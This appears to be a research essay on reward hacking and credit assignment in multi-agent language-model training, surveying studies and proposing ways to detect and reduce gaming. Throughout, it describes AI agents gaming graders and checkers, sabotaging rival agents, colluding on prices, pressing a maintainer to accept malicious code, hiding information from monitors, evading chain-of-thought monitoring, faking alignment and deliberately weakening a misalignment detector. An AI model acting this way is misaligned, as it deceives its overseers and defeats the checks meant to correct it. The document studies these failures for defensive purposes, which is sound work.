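In one experiment, groups of Claude agents had twelve hours to build a computer game together. Agents from the older models often edited the same files, but much of their work conflicted and never became part of the game. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview agents avoided these conflicts mostly by working in separate files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents edited the same files and still combined most of their work.

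In another experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without knowing about the others. With every model tested, the copies began to sabotage their rivals. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its 120 runs, while most runs with the two oldest models ended by force or never settled. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, although they could talk to one another.

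Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't emerge naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent individually. That makes it more likely that something in their training, and not just their capability, helped OpenAI's agents cooperate. It isn't specific evidence for summed reward, because training could also have produced obedience or habits from using a collaboration tool.

The comparison is also weak because the agents rewriting the program had incompatible goals, whereas OpenAI's agents all faced the same scorer and could all use the same method to fool it. Claude agents also cooperated when each of them could profit from it. In a pricing game, Anthropic told between three and eight agents to maximise their own profits. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and even those without one matched one another's prices to the penny.

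The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* mentions another counterexample, this one outside the laboratory, in which Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. So besides any difference in training, OpenAI's agents may have been in circumstances that favoured cooperation. None of Anthropic's experiments gave an agent the choice of ruining its own score to help others.

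So many of OpenAI's agents may have acted alike because copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their first branch of the code the same name. Once one copy had a reason to join the attack, most of the others probably had it too. The 700 attackers are therefore closer to one observation repeated many times than to 700 independent signs of loyalty to the group.

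### An experiment that could decide

The explanations predict different behaviour when researchers control who benefits and who asks.

| Explanation | Unrequested sacrifice | Effect of a larger benefit to others | Response to a costly, useless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | Common on hard tasks | Strong | Refuse |
| Learned obedience | Rare | Weak | Comply |
| Generalisation without group reward | Rare unless the agent's own score seems lost | Weak when helping is costly | Refuse |

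To test them, researchers could train several versions of one model on the same tasks with the same collaboration tool, changing only the reward. One version would be rewarded for its own score, another for the sum of the group's scores, and a third, working as a subagent, for the orchestrator's result. A fourth would have no team training. Each reward would need several separate training runs, because even a thousand copies of the model from one run would mostly make the same choice.

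All the versions would then face new tasks on which each agent has a separate score and can submit only once. An agent could use its submission to find out which answer format the scorer accepts and tell the others, but it would then fail its own task. The researchers would vary the agent's chance of success, the number of agents that would benefit, and whether another agent had asked for the information. If the version trained on its own score gave up its submission as often as the one trained on summed scores, group reward would not be necessary for this behavior. If only the agents previously trained as subagents gave up their submissions, and did so even for useless requests, that would be strong evidence that obedience explains the behavior.

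This would show which kind of training produces sacrifice, but not whether the agents were still pursuing reward. An agent trained on summed scores might give up its submission because it wrongly expects a share of the group's total. To test this with Højmark and colleagues' method, researchers could have one copy of the trained model read documents describing graders that add up the group's scores, and another read about graders that score each agent alone. If the second copy sacrificed much less often, its behaviour would depend on the reward it expected. If both sacrificed equally often, and the researchers had confirmed that they believed the documents, a reinforced habit would be the better explanation.

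Outside researchers could run all of this on open models, but not on the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had deactivated and encrypted that model and restricted researchers' access to it. Experiments on other models could show which rewards can produce such behaviour, but identifying the reward that produced it in July would require OpenAI's training records.

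## Detecting the divergence

Outsiders rarely learn how a developer rewarded its agents. The developer knows, and can rerun the system with one thing changed. Some tests for a gap need no training, while others need a trained system. Several tests detect only one of the two gaps, so a system can pass one test perfectly and fail another.

### Sampling single changes

The test that takes the least compute can be run on a reward before anyone trains on it. The developer picks a random situation, changes one component's action while keeping the other components' actions the same, and notes whether the component's reward g_i and the system's objective G move in the same direction. Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, use "degree of factoredness" for the share of such changes in which g_i and G move in the same direction.

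Suppose three of the four drivers from the earlier example choose their roads at random while the fourth moves from road B to road A. There are eight possible combinations of the three drivers' choices.

| Others on A | Ways | Change in own-time reward | Change in difference reward | Change in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| 1 | 3 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

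The own-time reward agrees with G in four of the eight cases, disagrees in three and doesn't change in the last, so its degree of factoredness is 0.5. The difference reward agrees in all eight.

The test result depends on which situations the developer samples. Drivers with the own-time reward settle with three or four cars on road A. No single driver's switch can then move the own-time reward and G in the same direction, so the degree of factoredness is 0 where training ends. Agogino and Tumer sampled random actions and found that sampling during learning made little difference in their simulation. The driver example shows that it can matter, so repeating the test during training is safer.

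Agogino and Tumer's formula counts a tie as a failure to agree. This is harmless for the drivers, because every switch changes G. But if G is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a model is right 90% of the time, two of its answers will differ in correctness only 18% of the time, so even G, compared with itself, would score only 0.18. Developers should report agreements, disagreements and ties separately.

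Agogino and Tumer tried the test on thirty simulated rovers exploring a plane with points of interest. Only the closest rover's observation of each point counted towards G. One candidate reward credited each rover for everything it observed, even if another rover was closer. On a map with many low-value points on the left and one valuable point on the right, the test showed that this reward tended to oppose G in the strip between them. That suggested rovers would stay on whichever side they reached first. In a harder version, where the points moved between episodes, the reward often opposed G in the situations that mattered most, and rovers trained on it got worse over time.

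Rovers with the shared reward also did poorly on the harder version. That reward is factored by definition, but its learnability was too low. Developers therefore need to measure both properties, which they can do from the same kind of samples.

A score below 1 doesn't rule out a reward, either. Agogino and Tumer also tested a difference reward based only on nearby rovers, which used about 3% of the information about the others' positions. It wasn't fully factored, but on the fixed map it produced better results than the exact difference reward, because the loss of accuracy mattered less than the reduction in noise. On the changing map, the exact version was better. Agogino and Tumer (2008) report in a later version of the work, *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments*, that the test finds good rewards about a hundred times faster than full simulations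 do.

The saving would probably be smaller for language models, since each sampled change means running all the later components again and grading a new result. The test also counts only the directions of changes, so a signal of G³ would get a perfect score even though it can favour the wrong action on average. The test can't reveal a specification gap, because it doesn't measure U. The difference reward agrees with G in all eight cases whether or not the cars on road B are disturbing a hospital.

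### Removing or replacing a component

Once a system is trained, the developer can remove one component and see whether G changes. This exposes components that earn reward without improving G, like the agent whose answers a router picked 80% of the time on questions its partner would have got right anyway. Removal tests a component's contribution more directly than measuring how much one agent's messages influence another's, since influence can be harmful.

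Removing components one at a time can make a useful component look useless. If two agents can each solve every problem, removing either leaves G unchanged, but removing both reduces it to zero. Developers who want to know which components are unnecessary also have to remove them in groups.

It can also make a useless component look useful. A solver that has always received a plan may do badly without one simply because it never trained that way. Replacing the component with its own version from before training often gives a better comparison. In the example of the confident style, training raised agent 1's reward, but restoring the plain-style version would raise G, which shows both that there is a local gap and that training exploited it. The developer still has to consider whether the partners have adapted. If two components have both moved from file format X to the better format Y, restoring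 the old version of only one makes the formats clash, and G falls to 0 even though the old version worked well enough with its old partner.

Zhang explains what such comparisons need to be valid. Both runs have to start from the same state, including any files, web pages or databases that the agents can change. Feeding a model the same text again doesn't restore them. The developer should also state what the replacement was, since the choice of replacement affects what the comparison measures, and repeat some runs unchanged to see how much the results vary by chance.

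That variation can be large. Suppose a system succeeds on 70% of tasks with a component and on 65% without it. If the runs are independent, the five-point difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 700 runs with the component and 700 without it.

Estimating a component's contribution from logs of past runs would take less compute, but Zhang proves that logs of text, actions and rewards sometimes can't show even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a planner reads a file that the logs leave out. It tells a solver to search the web on half the tasks and to answer from memory on the other half, and every task succeeds. Searching might work on all the tasks and answering from memory only on the half where the planner chose it, which would make searching better by 50 percentage points on average. But the reverse could equally be true, with answering from memory always working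 and searching working only where the planner chose it. The logs would be identical in both cases, and only new runs with the instructions swapped could distinguish them.

### A measure that training never touches

Sampling and removal both use G as the standard, so a developer who relies on them will miss any fault in G. To find such a fault, the developer needs a separate measure that is closer to U and doesn't affect any component's reward. The developer plots this measure alongside g_i and G during training. If g_i rises while G stalls or falls, there is probably a local gap. If G rises while the separate measure falls, there is probably a specification gap.

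Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study listed by the machine learning conference ICML, managed to observe both. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria with weights w_k. A judge model decided whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was

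Σ w_k · v_k / Σ w_k

where v_k is 1 if the judge considered criterion k met and 0 otherwise.

The researchers then had a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, apply the same rubrics to the same answers. They did not use the panel's verdicts in training. If G is the score under a correct reading of the rubric, the difference between the training judge's scores and the panel's scores estimates the local gap. To look for faults in the rubrics themselves, they also had the panel compare answers without any rubric, which gives a rough substitute for U.

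The researchers trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular checkpoints, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. The last column of the table compares the trained model with the untrained one on overall quality, judged without the rubric on a seven-point scale.

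| Subject and training judge | Judge's agreement with panel | New credits the panel rejected | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% | −2.26 |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 15–21% | −0.95 |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% | −1.65 |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 19–28% | −0.31 |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

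The rising shares of rejected credits don't by themselves show that the model is exploiting the judge more. A judge that makes random errors will always credit some criteria by mistake, and these mistakes become a larger share of the new credits as the model runs out of real improvements to make. The growing gap between the training reward and the panel's score doesn't have this problem.

Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly credited an answer with meeting a criterion. In 36% of them the judge had accepted part of what the criterion required, in 35% it had credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it had accepted something related but too vague. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both, so exploiting the strong judge may not take a very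 different strategy.

The rubrics had a separate fault. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. Training had made the answers more complete, by 1.07 points, but less accurate by 0.85, less relevant by 1.10 and less concise by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and about 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. The model probably learned to add material because of this, though the researchers didn't test that by changing the weights.

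The better judge reduced the loss of quality in both subjects, so closing the local gap also helped with U here, whereas it made things worse with the drivers and the hospital. Developers can't tell in advance which will happen, so they have good reason to plot a separate measure even when the judge seems reliable.

These results come from one training run per setup, and the standard of comparison was a panel of three other models. One of those models and both training judges come from OpenAI, so they may share some errors. The panel's overall preference also doesn't measure whether patients would be better off.

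Grading every checkpoint with a panel of three frontier models is expensive, and Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign. They had the model write answers given the rubric, then calculated how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak judges' scores gave no reason to stop training. But the difference depends on the rubric, so it can't reveal the rubric's faults. In the medical run with the strong judge, it kept shrinking until training ended, although the panel preferred the untrained model's answers overall.

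A separate measure also loses its value if developers base too many choices on it. Stopping one run when the measure peaks does little harm. But if they try fifty reward designs and keep the one that scores best, they are selecting for anything that raises the measure, including its errors. They then need another measure, which they haven't used to make choices, to check the design they kept.

### Reading transcripts and reasoning

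Developers can tell from scores that something has gone wrong, but often not how. To find out, they read what the components wrote, including the reasoning that many language models produce before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes automated monitors that read this reasoning and flag anything suspicious. Training usually rewards the final result without grading the reasoning directly, so the reasoning may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat.

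Reading a model's reasoning can reveal either gap. The model might write that the judge prefers confident answers (a local gap) or that the tests don't cover a case it has skipped (a specification gap). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

Reward hacking doesn't require a plan, so transcripts may contain no evidence of it. The agent that learned to run right instead of looking for the coin would have had no plan to write down. OpenAI's search of its training records for collaboration had the same limit. In a system of many components, each transcript may also look reasonable by itself. A writer who produces short articles and an editor who checks them quickly might both give sensible explanations of their work, even though the harm is visible in the magazine as a whole.

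Monitors also make mistakes, which matters a lot when cheating is rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 runs involve cheating, and that a monitor flags 95% of those and 1% of the honest ones. It flags 95 cheating runs and 999 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven is correct. The monitor is still useful for choosing which runs people should read, but penalising every flagged run would mostly penalise honest runs.

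Deliberately planting a fault is one way to find out how much a detector misses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that gives judges known biases, along with an automated system for detecting the resulting hacking. The paper describes detecting hacking from the training records of open-ended tasks as largely unexplored. Most earlier methods were for tasks with a definite answer, which have explicit rules to break. Flattery, self-praise and padding are harder to identify as hacking because honest answers can contain some of each.

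Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can make the reasoning less informative. OpenAI says that researchers there and across the industry worry about this effect, which new sources of data or larger models could also produce. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released many of OpenAI's tests of how well monitors work, and called monitorability an important part of the company's safety strategy.

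In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that keeping models' reasoning monitorable is a core goal of its research. It also reports that models of this class could evade its monitors in adversarial tests, mostly when instructed to do so. It found no sign of models hiding their reasoning inside unrelated text, and concludes that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

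According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed that OpenAI had built Astra with looped Transformers, an architecture that could let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. They were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Developers who depend on reading their agents' reasoning would be wise to maintain the other tests as well.

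### Agents that report one another

The other agents in a system see more of its work than any human reader could and might notice cheating first. A 2026 Google DeepMind study accidentally gave some evidence of this. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* calls it a case study rather than a benchmark, because the researchers set out to study how a large group of agents collaborates.

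In *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026), researchers asked 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean. The agents had a public message board, private messages, a shared library of accepted proofs and a channel for reporting bugs. Their instructions required genuine proofs. An automatic checker decided which proofs to accept, and the first accepted proof of a statement closed that statement to the other agents.

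The agents had proved 37 statements correctly when one of them found a way to exploit a weakness in the checker. Accepted proofs went into the library automatically, so other agents could see how the exploit worked, and some shared it in private messages. Within about 27 minutes, the agents had used it on all 34 remaining statements.

Of the 38 agents that knew of the exploit, 24 objected, nine cheated from the start of this period, and five began cheating after first following the rules. The other 62 never learned of it. One agent noticed suspicious proofs in the library after losing a difficult problem. It warned others, filed bug reports and stopped working until someone restored the integrity of the system. Another confirmed the weakness, told the others not to use it and reported it. Several agents suggested better checks.

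This was a specification gap that the score alone would not have revealed, because the checker had accepted proofs of all 71 statements. The agents could recognise the problem because they had been told what the researchers really wanted. If each agent had known only its own small task, they might have had nothing to compare the score with.

The agents' reports also had no effect at the time. The agents couldn't remove false proofs, reopen problems or block the cheats, and nobody was watching the bug channel in real time. For such reports to be useful, a developer has to read them before an exploit spreads.

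The more serious doubt is whether agents would still report one another after training. DeepMind's agents worked from instructions and had not been trained for this setting. If developers had trained them with a shared reward equal to the number of accepted proofs, exposing the false ones would have cut everyone's reward from 71 to 37, so training would have discouraged reporting. Rewarding each agent for its own accepted proofs would give honest agents a reason to report false ones, since a successful complaint could reopen a problem. But it would also give them a reason to complain about genuine proofs, unless someone checked the complaints.

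Copies of one model can all miss the same problem, so if none of the 100 had reported one, that would have been weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

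## Reducing gaming that better credit does not remove

Assigning credit more accurately can't fix an error in the score G. Suppose G = U + E, where U is the true value of a result and E is the amount by which the score overstates it. A difference reward includes a component's effect on E as well as on U, so a component that learns to exploit an error in the score receives full credit for doing so.

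### Three agents and a weak judge

An unreviewed student project from a Stanford course, Andrew Park's *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, seems at first to show the opposite. Park trained teams of language models under a judge weaker than they were.

Three copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with its own trainable adapter, discussed a programming problem in a channel that their instructions described as private. One of them then submitted a program. A frozen 3-billion-parameter Llama model acted as the judge. It read the discussion and the program and gave a score between 0 and 1, which served as the reward. Park measured true success separately by running the problem's tests, which the judge never saw.

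Some teams shared the judge's score as a reward. In others, the judge graded each agent directly. Under counterfactual credit, each agent's reward was the judge's score minus the score with that agent's contribution replaced by a fresh sample. The table shows averages over five training runs, measured on 50 held-out problems after 240 steps.

| Credit rule | Judge's score | True success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
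| Single agent | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Shared reward | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Judge grades each agent | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Park concludes that counterfactual credit nearly eliminates the gaming. But the gap is the difference between the judge's average score and the team's success rate, and it can be small even if the judge can't tell good programs from bad ones. If a team succeeds 60% of the time, a judge that gave every program 0.63 would also show a gap of 0.03. Park's judge was only somewhat better. Across all the held-out tests, it gave an average of 0.73 to programs that passed and 0.61 to programs that failed. Dividing such a score differently among the parts can't make it more informative about correctness.

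The team with counterfactual credit also scored lower with the judge than the team with shared reward. If better credit had simply made training more efficient, the team's score should have been at least as high. One possible reason is that the credit, as Park describes it, multiplies the attempt's advantage (its score relative to the group average) instead of replacing it. Suppose an attempt has an advantage of −1 and one agent's contribution lowered its score by 0.2. Multiplying −1 by −0.2 gives +0.2, so training would reinforce the harmful contribution. If the code follows this description, the team wasn't learning from a true difference reward, and it may have gamed the judge less because its training was less effective at raising the judge's score.

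Held-out accuracy was flat or falling under every rule between steps 120 and 240. True success on the training problems rose over the full run, by 0.15 with shared reward and 0.13 with counterfactual credit. Overfitting to the 200 training problems would explain both results. Park instead takes them as a sign that the later training taught the system to please the judge, but that wouldn't make more programs pass the training problems' tests.

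### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers can keep an imperfect score and limit how far training may change behaviour to raise it. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty for distance from the reference policy, because a score that fits ordinary behaviour becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from that behaviour.

Let μ_π(s, a) be the share of its time that policy π spends in state s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. The chi-squared distance from the reference policy is

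χ² = average of (μ_π(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a) − 1)

where the average is over the states and actions that π visits. Training then maximises

J(π) − λ · √χ²

Here J(π) is the average proxy reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a suitable value is λ = σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy and r is the proxy reward's correlation with the true reward. With this value, any policy whose penalised reward exceeds the reference policy's also earns more true reward.

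For example, if the cleaning robot that earned reward only for the attic has a reference policy that cleans each room half the time, σ is 0.5, r is about 0.58 and λ is about 0.41.

| Policy | Proxy reward | χ² | Penalised reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Always the attic, other rooms half the time | 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 2.0 |
| Only the attic | 1 | 7 | −0.08 | 1.0 |

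The last two policies earn the same proxy reward, but the penalty favours the one that keeps cleaning the other rooms.

Developers of chatbots usually penalise a different distance, the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, but Laidlaw and colleagues argue that small changes in each action can add up. In their diabetes simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy by this measure, yet the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range. They prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. A penalty on visited states measures the change in glucose directly.

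Li and colleagues prefer chi-squared to KL because KL grows only with the logarithm of how much more common a behaviour has become. If a policy does something 1,000 times as often as the reference policy, that behaviour counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the chi-squared average. They also cite an earlier finding that a KL penalty on actions fails when used alone if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare outputs get hugely inflated scores.

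The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic control | Diabetes care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2,280 | −12.26 | −72,600 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57,380 | −29.57 | −599,000 |
| Proxy, KL on action probabilities | −1,330 | −12.20 | −73,400 |
| Proxy, chi-squared on states and actions | −1,150 | −11.17 | −47,600 |
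| True reward | −930 | −2.65 | −43,400 |

Either penalty prevented the disasters, but with the usual one, pandemic control and diabetes care stayed about where they started. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the distance between visited states is the same as the distance between action probabilities, so only the choice of chi-squared or KL matters. The chatbot's true reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 without a penalty.

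These results somewhat overstate what a developer could achieve, because the researchers picked the best penalty strengths using the true reward, which a developer usually can't measure. The formula for λ also requires the true reward, since r is the correlation with it, but a developer could estimate r by having people carefully grade a sample of ordinary behaviour. The penalty also discourages good but unusual behaviour. In pandemic control, training with the penalty achieved only a small part of the improvement possible with the true reward.

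The states that one component visits depend on what the other components do. Keeping each component's action probabilities close to its own reference policy therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole system stays near familiar states. Penalizing the distance between the system's joint states and familiar ones would be safer, but estimating that distance requires training an extra network.

The usual KL penalty may also be too weak to stop a simple exploit. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes training four open models on programming tasks with loopholes. The prompts described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most of the three penalty strengths tried, one of which was zero. In two runs of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo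 model, the one with the stronger penalty cheated about as often but was much more likely to write reasoning that didn't match what it did. If this holds more generally, a stronger penalty could make cheating harder to detect by reading the model's reasoning.

### Rewarding approval instead of outcomes

Much of the gaming in earlier sections happened because a component's signal differed from G, but a local signal can also prevent gaming that the full reward causes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *MONA*. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval.

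Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action according to the reward for that step plus all the rewards that follow. MONA reinforces it according to

r_t + approval_t

where r_t is the immediate reward and approval_t is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually happens. An agent can still learn to make long-term plans, but only plans that look good to the overseer in advance.

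In one test, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The program's reward depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed. Suppose that easy and thorough tests both earn 1 for correctness, and that the program then earns 1 with easy tests and 0.6 with thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the sum of both rewards, which is 2 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA credits that step only with the reward for the tests themselves, which is 1 in both cases.

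The experiment matched this prediction. The model with ordinary training learned to write tests that were trivial to pass because they all had the same answer. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. The same judge scored both models in the same way, and the only difference was whether the test-writing step also received credit for the program's reward. The setting was artificial in one respect, because the researchers told the model to program badly at the start so that training had something to improve.

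In a second test, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality in the original application greatly reduced the accuracy of its decisions. With MONA, the same change had no effect, and the model was about as accurate as possible without knowing the nationality.

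The protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues also tried having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and basing the approval on the resulting score. The hidden signals came back, because the rewriting step could still gain by influencing the frozen copy. Human predictions can cause the same problem. If the overseer relied on a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high score, and the approval would reward the hidden signal without the overseer knowing it was there.

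MONA also does not prevent gaming that takes a single step. The program-writing step could still list the expected answers instead of solving the problem, and a model could learn to flatter the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

MONA's drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would have great difficulty learning such a move. They also expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary training almost by definition, so in January 2025 they advised developers not to use it yet, while the risks from AI systems were still limited. The attack on Hugging Face makes that advice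 less convincing for agents that work on security tasks. But the MONA experiments with language models had at most two steps, so how much performance a modern agent would lose is unknown.

### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

If some cheating will earn reward anyway, developers can try to limit what else the model learns from it. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of this effect in models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks.

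According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imagined criminals and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not when programming.

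Inoculation prompting tells a model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable. In Anthropic's experiments, this greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour that followed from cheating, while strict warnings against cheating increased it. Anthropic says it already uses the technique to train Claude, as a safeguard against cheating that the company fails to notice.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes the mechanism as "explaining away". If the instruction already makes an answer likely, training doesn't need to change the model as much to produce it. Suppose a model cheats 1% of the time without the instruction and 50% with it, and training raises either rate to 90%. The log-probability of cheating rises by ln(90), or about 4.5, without the instruction, but only by ln(1.8), or about 0.6, with it. When the rise is smaller, training is less likely to alter the model's general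 character.

This also implies that the instruction must get the model to produce the unwanted behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that many such prompts failed to do so before training, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. It cites earlier work showing that prompts that produce more of the behaviour also tend to protect better.

Independent tests have had mixed results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation became more misaligned on a measure that included blackmail and framing a colleague for a crime. Models trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. The researchers ran each version five times, so this is fairly strong confirmation.

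They also tried to teach the same message in advance, using about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke approvingly of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models without inoculation. Its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, while the runs without inoculation scored 0.25 to 0.36. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will learn the right lesson from later training because it endorses the message in conversation.

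Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts in a small Olmo model, and runs that used the prompts had the highest rates on two of their misalignment tests. They trained only one model per prompt, so this is weak evidence against the technique, but it suggests that the benefit may depend on the model or the training setup.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time when the instruction was present during training and almost never after its removal. This is encouraging if the instruction never returns, but the models may have learned to behave badly only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with inoculation prompts passed ordinary tests but misbehaved when a new prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if the new prompt was harmless or had the opposite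 meaning. The effect was weaker, but still present, when models learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how developers train frontier models.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related method, teaching a model to associate unsafe behaviour with an invented word. Without any cue, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 on questions similar to its training and 0.17 on other questions. A prompt with the ordinary word "quarantine" raised these scores to 0.51 and 0.37. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that brought back the most bad behaviour also put the model in internal states close to those of its inoculated training. Those states predicted the behaviour better than the prompts' wording did. The evidence is a correlation in one family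 of models, but it suggests that filtering out particular words would not be enough.

This is a particular concern for agents that read one another's messages. If one agent writes that the scorer accepts a trick, or that everyone is using it, the message could resemble an inoculation prompt closely enough to have the same effect. Before deploying inoculated agents, developers could test for this by sending them such messages.

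Inoculation prompting also leaves G unchanged, so training still rewards answers that don't solve the problem. In Golechha and colleagues' runs, the models whose prompts encouraged cheating learned to cheat fastest.

### Repairing tasks and graders

The most direct remedy is to correct G, which includes removing tasks that nobody can solve honestly. Under GRPO, such tasks can strongly reinforce cheating. Suppose one of eight attempts cheats and earns 1 while the other seven fail. GRPO scales rewards within the group, so the cheating attempt gets an update weight of 2.65. If the task were solvable and four honest attempts also passed, the cheating attempt and each honest one would get 0.77. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents mostly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, so this may matter in practice too.

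To induce cheating, Jose and Stastny changed the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct programs failed. A model could still pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by listing the expected outputs. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it eventually did so almost every time. When the researchers closed these loopholes, training didn't produce the same rise in misalignment. Golechha and colleagues made a similar comparison, and most of their models became more misaligned with the loopholes open than in the same training with them closed.

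A developer can look for both kinds of fault before training starts. They can run a known correct solution through the grader to check that an honest attempt can pass. They can also run an empty program, a program that exits early and a program that lists the expected outputs to see whether the grader accepts obvious cheats. Testing on fresh inputs catches programs that only list memorised outputs. A task that no model has solved may be impossible or only hard, and removing all such tasks would discard some of the most useful ones. A correct solution can distinguish the two, if someone can write it.

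Impossible tasks are useful for detecting cheating. Since no honest program can pass, every pass means that either the program cheated or the task has a mistake. Developers can see this without interpreting the model's reasoning. They should keep these tasks separate from the ones that produce training rewards.

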